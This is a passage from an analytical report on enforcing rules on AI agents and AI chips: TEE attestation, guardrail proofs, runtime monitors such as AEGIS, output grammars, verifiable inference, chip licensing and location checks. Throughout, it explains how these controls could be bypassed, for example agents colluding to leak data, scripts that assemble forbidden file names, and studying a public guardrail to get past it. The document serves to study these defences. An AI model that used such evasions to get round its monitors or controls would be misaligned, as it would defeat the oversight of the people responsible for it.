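A server can refuse only the requests it receives. A model stored on the laptop can write text, and the agent can read files on the laptop's disk, without using any outside system. Kodathala therefore leaves harmful text out of the gateway's scope.

Defenders of server-side decisions can reply that files and text seldom do harm by themselves. To steal money or leak customer data, the agent eventually has to reach a payment system, a mail server or the internet, and the server can stop it there. This reply holds when the rule-maker controls the resource the agent needs, as the cases below show for the employer.

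| Harm | What the agent needs | Can the employer's server stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing a false refund | The company's payment system | Yes, if that system requires the server's permit |
| Emailing customer data from a company account | The company's mail server | Yes, on the same condition |
| Uploading a local file to a stranger's website | An internet connection | Only if all traffic must pass through a company gateway |
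| Attacking another organisation's computers | An internet connection | Only if all traffic must pass through a company gateway |
| Deleting files on the laptop | Nothing outside it | No |
| Writing malware that the user then spreads by other means | Nothing outside the laptop | No |

Uploads and attacks on outsiders need an outside resource, but the employer doesn't own it. A developer can bypass the company gateway by connecting the laptop to a phone's mobile network. Kodathala cites reports of a state-sponsored espionage campaign against roughly 30 targets in which hijacked coding agents did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. A permit server protects such targets only if the attackers' traffic has to pass through it or the targets' systems require its permits.

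The answer also weakens once the server has released data to the laptop. If the server lets the agent read customer records for a report, the agent can save a copy, and the shared ledger won't record what the agent does with that copy on the laptop, or that the developer photographed the screen. The ledger still helps if the agent later tries to send data through a company system, because the decision point can take into account that the agent has read sensitive records.

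An employer can reduce the problem by keeping source code, records and keys on company servers instead of the laptop and having the agent work on them there. A model's maker can use the same method only if it keeps the model, or a necessary part of it, on its own servers, and the system is then no longer fully local. A government cannot use this method to stop people from generating certain text with a model they have already downloaded, because the model needs nothing from a server to do so.

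## The case for enforcement inside protected hardware that can prove what it runs

A model on the laptop's disk can run without a server unless its maker ships it encrypted. The laptop then needs a key to run it, and the maker can choose which software receives that key. People who favour protected hardware would give the key only to software that applies the rules inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). That software would enforce the rules on the laptop itself, without a round trip to a server for each action. The rules would also cover work that never leaves the laptop, such as writing malware.

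The main attraction is that the employer doesn't have to trust whoever administers the machine. A developer with administrator rights can still load a modified program into the TEE, but a remote checker can detect the change from the processor's signed report.

Checking an AI agent's credentials doesn't prove what its machine is running. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), which classifies ways to manage the identities of AI systems, points out that an agent can hold valid credentials while running a compromised model on a machine somebody has tampered with.

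The employer still has to trust the chip maker and the people who wrote the enforcement software, and whoever holds the laptop may be able to attack the chip physically.

### From source code to a released key

Suppose the employer wants the agent and its local model to run only under the two rules, and has encrypted the model and the secrets folder. The sequence below combines steps from several published designs.

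1. The employer builds the enforcement software and publishes its source code. If the build process always turns the same source into the same file, anyone can repeat it and compute the same hash. If the source stays private, outsiders have to rely on an auditor who has read it.
2. The employer records the software's hash on a list of approved versions. Bicakci would have the organisation sign such a list and put it in a public log when it adopts a policy, so that it can't quietly change later what counted as approved. The hash can also cover the model and its standing instructions.
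3. The laptop's processor loads the software into the TEE and measures it before it runs.
4. The software downloads the rules and checks their signature against the employer's public key. That key is part of the measured program, so the developer can't substitute another one without changing the measurement.
5. The software creates a fresh pair of keys and keeps the secret one inside the TEE. The processor then signs a report that contains the measurement, the server's nonce, a hash of the rules in force and the new public key.
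6. The server makes the usual attestation checks, confirms that the chip belongs to one of the company's laptops, and checks that the hash of the rules matches the current ones.
7. If every check passes, the server encrypts the model's key with the public key from the report and sends it. Only the TEE that produced the report has the matching secret key, so another program that intercepts the message can't read it.

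The hash of the rules in step 5 prevents an attacker from pairing approved software with an older, laxer policy. Because the rules are kept outside the measured program, the employer can change them without approving a new version of the software. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published a standard format for attestation reports, the Entity Attestation Token, in 2025. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) combines the IETF's attestation framework with records of what agents did.

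Until step 7, the employer has only received information. A developer who loads a modified program fails the check, but without that step the program would work just as well as the approved one. If the server withholds the key, the modified program can't use the encrypted file. *EigenAI* (2026), a system for running models so that others can verify the results, includes a similar exchange with a key-management service. The TEE reconstructs a secret key in its own memory, decrypts the data, does its work and then erases its secrets.

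The employer can also make the key temporary by having the software erase it after a set number of actions. To get a key again, the software has to pass the checks under the rules current at that time. A count of actions suits a TEE better than a time limit, since many TEEs have no trustworthy clock. Restarting the laptop resets the count, but it also wipes the key if the software kept it only in protected memory.

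The method depends on the decrypted model staying inside protected hardware. Large models normally run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the GPU needs this protection as well as the main processor. If the decrypted model leaks even once, anyone who has it can run it with any software, and the server can no longer stop them by withholding the decryption key.

A TEE protects what is inside it but doesn't control the rest of the machine. An agent running outside the TEE can open an unencrypted secrets folder through the operating system, bypassing the enforcement software. Encrypting the folder prevents this if only the enforcement software can obtain the key. Even then, the developer can download a different model that its maker has published unencrypted. This approach is therefore better suited to companies that keep their models closed than to governments that want to restrict models already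 in circulation.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built and tested the measuring and reporting steps in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. In their setting, the distant party is a user. A developer offers an agent as an online service and claims that a guardrail, a filter for unsafe or false output, checks its answers. The user can't see whether the guardrail runs, and the developer doesn't want to reveal how the agent works.

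In this design, the trusted execution environment (TEE) holds a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail and relays all the agent's inputs and outputs, including tool calls. The processor measures the wrapper but not the developer's private agent, which loads afterwards, so the developer can change the agent without losing the proof. For each answer, the TEE signs a report containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the question and answer. The user computes the expected measurement from the public code, compares it with the one in the report and checks the signature, without asking any third party.

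They tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and replies to people in chat services, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its model. The TEE was Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which isolates part of a rented server. The two guardrails were Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a tool that extracts factual claims from an answer and checks them by searching the web.

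The proof was tested by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100 and the answer in another 100. The user's check caught every change. Hashes and signatures are meant to catch such changes, so the result mainly shows that the implementation works as designed. The trials didn't include more inventive attacks.

The table gives the average time for each step.

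| Step | Without the TEE | With the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 seconds | 0.55 seconds |
| Answer in the content-safety test | 2.05 seconds | 2.83 seconds |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 seconds | 20.41 seconds |
| Answer in the factual test | 1.93 seconds | 2.41 seconds |
| Producing the report | None | 0.10 seconds |
| Checking the report | None | 0.005 seconds |

Jin, Duan and colleagues put the overall delay at 34% on average and consider it acceptable for a chatbot. The percentage is only a rough guide because the times varied widely and every model call went to an outside service. Most of the delay came from encryption and routing network traffic in and out of the TEE, while the report itself added little.

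The protected server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw. Over a month of continuous use, that is about $140 instead of $7.50. The protected server cost more mainly because Nitro Enclaves keeps the whole guardrail environment in memory, including a small operating system, and so needs a larger server.

They warn against treating the proof as evidence that an agent is safe, because a guardrail that runs correctly can still be wrong. In their tests, Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe content, and only 59% of what it flagged was unsafe. Loki caught 81% of the false claims. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and find ways past it. Their example is a financial news agent that carries a valid proof while misleading its users.

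The wrapper may also contain a flaw that lets the unmeasured agent run commands inside the TEE and bypass the guardrail. One suggestion is to let developers add text instructions to the wrapper but no code. A second suggestion is that users accept proofs only for guardrails that the wider community considers good, though no settled list of these exists.

Using outside services also weakens the test. Llama Guard ran on a service outside the TEE, so the proof covers the code that called the model and acted on its verdict, but not the model itself. The wrapper can verify that it has reached the genuine service, but the user still has to decide whether to trust that service. In the Telegram demonstration, the signed hash covered only the answer, not the question, so a dishonest developer could pass off a genuine answer to one question as the answer to another.

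A small measured program can contain an agent that nobody has measured, which helps the employer because agents change often and each new version would otherwise need approval. But the user in this test only receives a report, and an answer without a valid proof still arrives. The developer also rented the server from Amazon, and the design relies on Amazon to handle the TEE properly, whereas the employee in the laptop example has the machine at home.

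### Checking what the agent does after it starts

An approved agent can follow malicious instructions hidden in a file, and its measurement will still match the approved one. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with AEGIS, a system for shared research computers that compares an agent's actions with its assigned job.

When a user submits a job, AEGIS links it to a signed profile that sets which files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, how long it may run and how much data it may send. The user can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model derive one from the job's description. Monitoring code in each machine's operating system records the files the agent opens, the connections it makes and the programs it starts. Every second, the machine sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile.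 Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job down, cut its access to files, suspend it, or end it and cancel its credentials.

The verifier also checks for cooperation between agents. If one agent writes to a location and another reads from it soon afterwards, the verifier raises an alert, because the first may be passing data to the second to send out.

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS on one large server against four kinds of attack, running each three times. It detected all 12 attacks, typically after half a second. The delay reflects the test's design, because they started each attack halfway between two summaries. When summaries came every ten seconds, detection took five seconds. In simulated runs of the same attacks, a tool that looks for data leaks, a file-access audit and a strict sandbox each detected two of the four, and monitoring each agent separately detected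 none. AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 legitimate actions, but that is too few to estimate its false alarm rate in normal use.

The agents typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes before detection. That matters little for a large research dataset, but a password or secret key can fit in 50 bytes, so AEGIS would be a poor way to protect the secrets folder. The reported times also end at detection, so they exclude the time it takes to suspend a job.

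AEGIS doesn't use a TEE, despite the paper's title. Software on each machine signs the summaries, and the design assumes that the operating system's core and the monitoring software are trustworthy. That assumption is reasonable on a university's cluster, where the university, not the attacker, administers the machines. On the laptop, a developer with administrator rights could change the monitor and sign false summaries. An employer could in principle run such a monitor inside a TEE and attest it, but the monitor would still depend on the operating system outside the TEE to report what the agent does there.

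*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) also calls one of its checks attestation. Before an agent runs, the system compares its model, its tools and a hash of its instructions with the approved versions. The checks run inside a single simulated program, with no signed hardware report. They would catch a wrong version installed by mistake, but a remote party could not tell whether someone who controls the program had faked the results.

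### Filtering the model's output inside the TEE

*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) describes a design that puts more of the enforcement inside protected hardware (a TEE). People write the rules and sign them with keys held outside the TEE. Enforcement software inside the TEE checks the signatures, combines the updates and turns the rules into a grammar, a formal description of every action the model may write.

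A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every possible token, and the software that runs the model picks the next one according to those scores. EHV sets the score of any token that would break the grammar to minus infinity, so its probability is zero. Sharma gives the example of a regulator that halves the maximum dose of the cancer drug vincristine, from 1.5 to 0.75 milligrams per square metre of body surface. Once the grammar includes the new limit, a medical agent can't write a dose above 0.75, regardless of its training or instructions.

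The filter is stricter than checking a finished command, because the model never produces the forbidden action. It suits a model stored on the laptop, where the two can run together. If the model runs in its maker's cloud, the filter has to run there too.

The grammar controls only the form of an action. A dose within the limit can still harm a patient taking an interacting drug, and Sharma acknowledges that the signed audit record would mark that dose as compliant. On the laptop, a grammar could prevent the agent from naming the secrets folder in a file-read request, but if it also allows the agent to write scripts, a script could assemble the folder's name from pieces when it runs. Grammars can also become very large, because in the worst case the sizes of the separate rules multiply.

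EHV links the agent's credentials to the TEE's measurement, so software elsewhere on the machine can't reuse them. This serves the same purpose as releasing a key after attestation. A full remote check takes at least 200 milliseconds, so EHV does one per period (60 seconds in the medical example) and compares only hashes in between. A new rule may therefore not take effect for up to 59 seconds. Sharma calculates that in that time, 5,000 agents each making 100 recommendations an hour could issue about 8,200 under the old rule. An emergency signal can shorten the delay, and the agents stop if they lose the connection for longer than the period.

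Sharma hasn't measured how the system performs. Enforcement in less than one millisecond is a design goal, and the paper sets out a plan for testing it. The evidence so far comes from a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified description of a system can reach. It found 324 distinct states and no case in which a forbidden action was permitted. The description had one agent, three possible actions and at most five versions of the policy, and it left out conflicts between simultaneous rule updates. A check like this can find mistakes in the logic, but it doesn't test the software or whether the grammar expresses the intended rule.

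The paper also gives two accounts of where the filtering happens. In one, the model runs on an untrusted GPU and the TEE on the main processor filters its scores. In the other, the filtering runs on the GPU to save time. If that GPU is untrusted, the laptop's owner could skip the filter. Even under the first account, the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are on the untrusted GPU, so withholding a decryption key wouldn't keep an unfiltered copy from the owner.

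Sharma puts the price of a protected cloud server at 10 to 20% above that of an equivalent ordinary one. The price difference was much larger in the Proof-of-Guardrail test, but that test compared a protected server with a far smaller ordinary one.

### Checking the computation instead of the machine

A checker can also try to verify a model's output without special hardware. One way is to run the same model on the same input and compare the results. Another is to require a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical certificate that a particular computation produced a particular result. Anyone can check it without seeing the computation's private inputs.

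Checking a result by re-running the model is hard because it can give different results on the same input. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result can depend on the order of the calculations, which changes with the hardware and with how many requests the machine handles at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which one large model answered the same question 1,000 times, always choosing its top-scoring token, and produced 80 different answers. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that a correct computation may therefore fail an exact comparison, and it tries to reproduce a GPU's rounding behaviour exactly. *EigenAI* instead tries to remove every source of variation, because its method compares results bit by bit.

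Karvonen and colleagues' method tolerates small differences in output. The provider and the checker use the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, and more than 98% of the tokens then match. From 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had substituted a compressed version of the model. It was less reliable at detecting subtler changes when the two sides used different types of GPU. The provider does almost no extra work, and the checker can process a finished answer faster than the model wrote it.

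The employer would still need a copy of the model and of the developer's questions and answers. A match would also show only that the approved model wrote the text, not which files the agent opened. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines this method with a TEE. The provider records hashes of intermediate results, and the client re-runs selected parts inside the TEE. Xia, Xu and Wang report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) that keeping those records slowed fine-tuning by 11 to 36%.

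Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in a chip maker, but they take much longer to produce. Xia and colleagues report about 13 minutes on a data-centre GPU to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Checking a proof takes from milliseconds to a few seconds. Newer systems, such as DeepProve, prove a whole generated answer at once. DeepProve proves 86 tokens a minute for a model with 270 million parameters, nearly 50 times smaller than the one Xia and colleagues used. At that rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 minutes.

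The company Attestable claims a far higher speed, 53 tokens a second, for a 31-billion-parameter model on one GPU. That is faster than people read, and if the figure is right, the usual objection that proofs take too much computation becomes much weaker. Xia and colleagues note that the figure comes from the company's blog and hasn't been peer reviewed. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a commentary from a consultancy, adds that as of 12 August outsiders had no way to re-run the tests and Attestable hadn't said which proof system it used.

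Faster methods check less of the calculation. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a full proof took 388 seconds to produce. Its own protocol took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the calculation (fixing the values so that nobody could alter them later) and under a hundredth of a millisecond to open each value for checking. But each check opens only the values along a path through the network, so it can miss errors elsewhere.

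| | Attested TEE | Re-running the model | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work for the machine under check | About a third more delay in the Proof-of-Guardrail test | Almost none | Minutes for one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model |
| Extra work for the checker | Milliseconds | One pass of the model over each answer it checks | Milliseconds to seconds |
| What the checker must trust | The chip maker and the TEE | Its own copy of the model | The mathematics of the proof system |
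| Can it keep a key from the machine's owner? | Yes, while the TEE holds | No | No |

The last row matters most for enforcement. A machine that produces a zero-knowledge proof must process the model and the data itself, so its owner can read both. The proof hides them from the checker, who may be the one trying to keep them from the owner. A better proof system could replace the attestation report, but it couldn't stop the developer from reading the decrypted model.

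Zero-knowledge proofs could still protect resources on the employer's side, such as a company database that refuses any request without a proof that the current rules allow it. These proofs should take much less computation than the ones above, because they involve checking a few rules rather than running a language model. As with a server that issues permits, this would cover only actions that need the database.

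## The case for chips that need a permit or report their location

Each method described so far relies on something the rule-maker can control, such as the agent's program, a company database or the key to an encrypted model. None of them works against a hostile owner of an open-weight model, whose maker has published the weights for anyone to download. But the model still has to run on a processor, and training one of the largest models takes tens of thousands of advanced processors.

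O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report on a 2024 workshop, that people can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world, whereas a chip is a physical object that a seller can refuse to supply. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Nvidia dominates design, TSMC in Taiwan dominates manufacturing, and the Dutch company ASML supplies machines that manufacturers need. As of 2023, high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced, so a rule aimed at them would not affect most users of electronics.

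The maker can also install a control before the chip leaves the factory, without the future owner's cooperation. Sellers might benefit from location reporting. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a government that knew where chips ended up would have less reason to extend such restrictions to other countries.

Supporters propose two controls. An offline licence is a signed permit that the chip checks by itself, and a chip without one stops working. A location check shows the rule-maker roughly where the chip is but leaves it running.

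### From request to shutdown

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes a minimal version of offline licensing. It would be an update to the chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs the chip, so existing chips could use it. The process has five steps.

1. The owner reads the ID number of each chip and sends the numbers to a regulator, which may also ask who the owner is, where the chips are and what they are for. Petrie notes that email would be enough.
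2. If the regulator approves, it creates a small file for each chip. The file contains the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The regulator signs the file with its secret key.
3. The owner loads the file onto the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that the ID is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance makes sense (it can't be negative, for example) and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
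4. The chip records the licence number as used, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally while the meter counts down.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it displays an error and refuses to compute anything.

The last three steps need no network connection, so the design also works for chips that their owners keep offline. Counting cycles also avoids a weakness of leases on a laptop, where a user can set the clock back. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which is just under six days of use for a chip that runs at two billion cycles a second.

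The regulator can't recall a licence once the owner has it. It can only stop issuing new ones, so an owner with a stock of unused licences could keep using its chips for months after a ban. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for an attestation report showing that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more. Honest owners also lose whatever remains of the current licence when they switch a chip off.

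### Three features the chip needs

The design depends on firmware verification, rollback protection and secure non-volatile memory. Each one blocks a way around the licence.

Firmware verification stops the owner from installing altered firmware that skips the licence check. The chip maker signs every release, and the chip won't start with firmware that lacks a valid signature. Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling an older release, which would have a genuine signature but no licence check. The chip keeps a counter that can only go up, and it rejects any release whose version number is below the counter. Secure non-volatile memory stores the number of the last licence used, keeps it without power and prevents the owner from rewriting it. With ordinary flash memory, an owner could copy the contents, use up a licence, restore the copy and use the same licence again.

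Nvidia's product brief for the H100, a widely used AI chip, describes firmware authentication and rollback protection. Petrie infers that the H100 also has secure memory, since rollback protection needs somewhere to store its counter.

It is unclear how much of that memory is free. Petrie's safest option is to record used licences in fuses that the chip can burn only once, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burned one fuse and a chip had 100 left, the fuses would last about eight years with monthly licences and less than two with weekly ones. Longer licences use fewer fuses, but they let a smuggled chip run for longer before it stops. Without secure memory, the chip could send the regulator a new request containing a random number every time it starts. That prevents old licences from being reused, but the chip then needs a reply from the regulator at every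 restart.

For chips already sold, Petrie suggests that governments compel owners to update, or that owners who refuse no longer get easy approval for future purchases. Neither measure would persuade a smuggler, who has no reason to install an update that disables the chip. A firmware licence would therefore work best on new chips and on chips whose owners want to buy more. A flaw in any signed release can also still be exploited on every chip that hasn't been updated since.

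Petrie concedes that a firmware design is vulnerable to physical attacks, although these may be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Anyone who stole the regulator's secret key could also issue valid licences, so Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each one.

### What anyone has built since

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept for hardware-enforced licensing would take about three months and a more robust version six. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026), a survey of published proposals, still listed such licensing among the ideas that lack working prototypes. Some of the parts exist. The H100 has secure boot and can produce attestation reports, and Intel sells Intel On Demand, which unlocks features already present in a processor. But nobody designed these to resist a hostile government that owns the chip and has it in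 its own laboratory.

Ansari also compares three designs for on-chip metering, which counts a chip's work on the chip itself. The cheapest would add a limit to counters that the H100 already has for operations, memory use and power. Nvidia built those counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so they offer little protection against a determined owner.

A later design by Petrie spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block needs regular authorisation and switches off a piece of essential circuitry when that authorisation runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough if each block must also resist physical attacks.

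The remaining design puts a separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but a single break-in defeats it. Ansari found no published work on how much this monitoring would slow the chip.

### Counting a training run in licences

A simple example shows what a regulator could do with such a meter. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second and each licence lasts 30 days, which is about 2.6 million seconds. The chip then does about 2.6 × 10^21 operations per licence. A training run of 10^26 operations, the level above which a US executive order (since revoked) required developers to report to the government, would need

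10^26 ÷ (2.6 × 10^21) ≈ 38,600 licences.

That means 38,600 chips for one month, or about 12,900 for three. Real chips don't work at full speed all the time, and if they averaged 40% of their maximum, the run would need about 96,500 licences. Either 38,600 or 96,500 licences would stand out among a regulator's applications. A university laboratory with 50 chips would need 50 licences a month, and even at full speed it would take 64 years to reach 10^26 operations.

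This can also work if chips only slow down when their licences expire. Ansari describes a variant from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its performance. Doing the same training run in one month would then take about 3.9 million unlicensed chips.

The example counts operations, whereas Petrie's licences count clock cycles. A regulator can convert cycles into a maximum number of operations if it knows how many the chip can do per cycle. But it can't tell from either count what the work was for. An applicant could claim to be forecasting the weather, or split one large project among several companies. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which a developer could disguise one training run of 5.8 × 10^23 operations as 58 separate runs.

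Small projects are a more serious gap. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. In the example, fine-tuning a model trained with 10^26 operations would need fewer than 390 licences. Developers can also use a large model's output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, and each year they need less computation to reach a given level of performance. Some start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections.

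Licences are therefore better suited to controlling who builds the largest models than who uses a published one. They could still limit someone who wants to run thousands of copies of an open-weight model at once, since that also takes many chips. They wouldn't affect a developer running a small model on a laptop, because these proposals don't cover laptop processors.

### Deciding slowly, metering quickly

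Somebody has to decide who gets licences and for how much work. Petrie leaves this to a regulator rather than the chip maker, which would have its own reasons not to refuse customers. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose instead that the people affected by an AI agent decide together how much computation it gets. They have modelled this system mathematically but haven't built it.

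The design has a slow part that runs online and a fast part that runs on the chip. In the slow part, people with verified identities contribute units of a special currency for or against the agent. The system adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total, which gives more weight to the number of contributors than to their wealth. If five supporters give 4 units each, their side scores (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100. One objector who gives 36 units scores 36. The agent may run, even though the objector spent more than the five supporters combined.

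An agent needs a larger voting lead to start than to continue. A separate safety certificate overrides the vote, so an agent cannot keep running outside its certified limits, however much support it has. If the agent passes, the system issues a signed licence that names the model and gives its budget, start and end dates, and the rules that apply.

The fast part is a controller on the AI chip. It deducts each piece of work from the budget and stops the agent when the budget or the time runs out. It does this without contacting the server, so the agent doesn't have to wait for permission before each action. The budget must be in units the hardware can count, such as operations, tokens, running time or tool calls. Enforcing an end date, unlike enforcing a cycle limit, also requires a trustworthy clock.

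Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that hardware can confirm which model ran and how much computation it used, but not whether it did any harm. An auditor or a court-like body has to judge that. They exclude agents that could cause catastrophic or irreversible damage, and general-purpose chatbots, which have no clear group of people to vote on them. An agent that allocates electricity for a town would fit better. They also leave open how to stop an agent from influencing the people who vote on it. Whoever holds the key that signs the licences can override the vote.

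### How ready the proposals are

Ansari's survey covers 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor how people use chips, six let an outsider verify claims about that use, and seven enforce rules. Ansari rates the readiness of each on a four-level scale from published accounts, and takes the more cautious rating where those accounts disagree. Some mechanisms appear at more than one level because a simple version is further along than a secure one.

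| Readiness | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Prototypes or working systems exist | Cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, inspections of data centres, export controls |
| Near term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Software that checks a chip's location, a register of chips, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Plausible but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, off-switches in hardware, licences enforced by hardware |
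| Speculative | An idea without a clear way to build it | Training runs that start only when several governments sign, limits inside chips on how many can work together |

The mechanisms that would stop a chip are less ready than those that would report on it. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip enforcement needs 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before enough of the new chips are in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. The approach also depends on only a few companies making advanced chips, and China is investing heavily in making its own.

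Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would use offline licences and hard limits on operations as a "pause button" for dangerous training runs worldwide. They argue strongly for the idea but concede that some of the hardware isn't ready to deploy. They also propose that an expert panel regularly revise the limit on operations, because better training methods make any fixed limit outdated.

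### Finding a chip by timing its reply

Location checks are closer to use than permits, and smuggling gives governments a reason to want them. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a 2025 article in the AI publication Transformer, describes how shell companies import chips legally into countries such as Malaysia, relabel them, ship them to China and then disappear. It cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China over three months.

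A server at a known place, called a landmark, can help locate a chip by sending it a nonce over the network, as in remote attestation, and timing how long the chip takes to return it signed. GPS is little help because its signals don't reach inside data centres and are easy to fake.

Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. If a server sends a chip a message and gets the reply t milliseconds later, the round trip is at most 200 × t km, so the chip is no more than 100 × t km away. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km.

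Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur and the landmark is there too. Shanghai is about 3,700 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 37 milliseconds. A reply in 10 milliseconds rules Shanghai out. But a reply in 40 milliseconds doesn't show that the chip is in Shanghai, since indirect cables, busy equipment or a slow response from the chip could cause the delay. Timing sets an upper limit on the distance but no lower limit. The owner therefore has to produce a fast reply as evidence of compliance, and the checker can't treat a slow one as proof of smuggling.

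Using several landmarks narrows down the chip's location. The reply time to each landmark gives a circle around it, and the chip must be inside all the circles. Near a border this may still not be enough. If the approved site is 100 km from the border, a landmark at the site needs a reply within one millisecond to show that the chip is not on the other side, and ordinary network equipment can take that long by itself. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, faster than light in fibre, so a checker who expects an attacker to use a radio link has to allow a radius of 1,500 km for a 10-millisecond reply.

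An owner can't cheat by putting a fast computer beside the landmark, because only the chip has the signing key, so the nonce has to travel to the chip and back. An owner who extracted the key could defeat the check.

Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100 chips with landmarks on Google's cloud servers. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, also cites H100 prototypes and quotes Nvidia as saying such checks are "technically feasible to develop". Neither source gives accuracy figures or describes how the checks performed against an owner who tried to defeat them.

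Cost estimates vary widely. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for several dozen landmarks. Transformer cites an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is small compared with the value of the smuggled chips.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already runs a service, Fleet Intelligence, that can report where its chips are. Customers install a small program on each machine, which sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud. When Nvidia introduced the service in December 2025, use was optional, and the company said its chips had no tracking hardware or kill switches. The service became generally available in May 2026.

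It reports power use, temperature, performance, faults and configuration, and gives the customer an inventory of chips. It can also check a chip's integrity through remote attestation, using a service run by Nvidia. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for software developers, this works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not the older H100.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that mainly rent out computing power for AI, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool will let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

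Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. O'Gara and colleagues give 100,000 as an example of how many chips a single leading developer may use for training, so the service has reached only a small part of the market. Nvidia hasn't explained how the service determines a chip's location, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply.

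Like the reports from Claude Code and Codex, these come from software on the customer's own machine. If that software isn't running, the chip works as before. Attestation doesn't by itself show where a chip is.

*NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* recounts a recent Bloomberg report that Blackwell servers had turned up in a Shanghai data centre. Their manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. If that customer had been running Fleet Intelligence, the servers would still have worked in Shanghai, but the tool's reports would probably have changed or stopped when the servers left, which would have given an auditor a reason to visit.

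### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, would legally require checks on exported chips. The original Senate text, published by the U.S. Congress, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require chips with built-in location verification. A 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee website also allowed other methods, including regular inspections and certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips. According to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025), a House committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026.

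A later amendment, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, gives the department a year. It requires exported chips to have a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether somebody has illegally diverted them, but doesn't specify a technology. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, companies could satisfy the Act with inspections, sworn statements or chips that signal their location. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, found that signalling was the cheapest option.

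Nvidia's trade association and the Chinese government have objected to such tracking. But the journalist Maggie Eastland reported in early December 2026 that the Act had cleared its last committee stage and would go into the final version of the annual defence bill with few changes. Congress had not yet passed that bill, although it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

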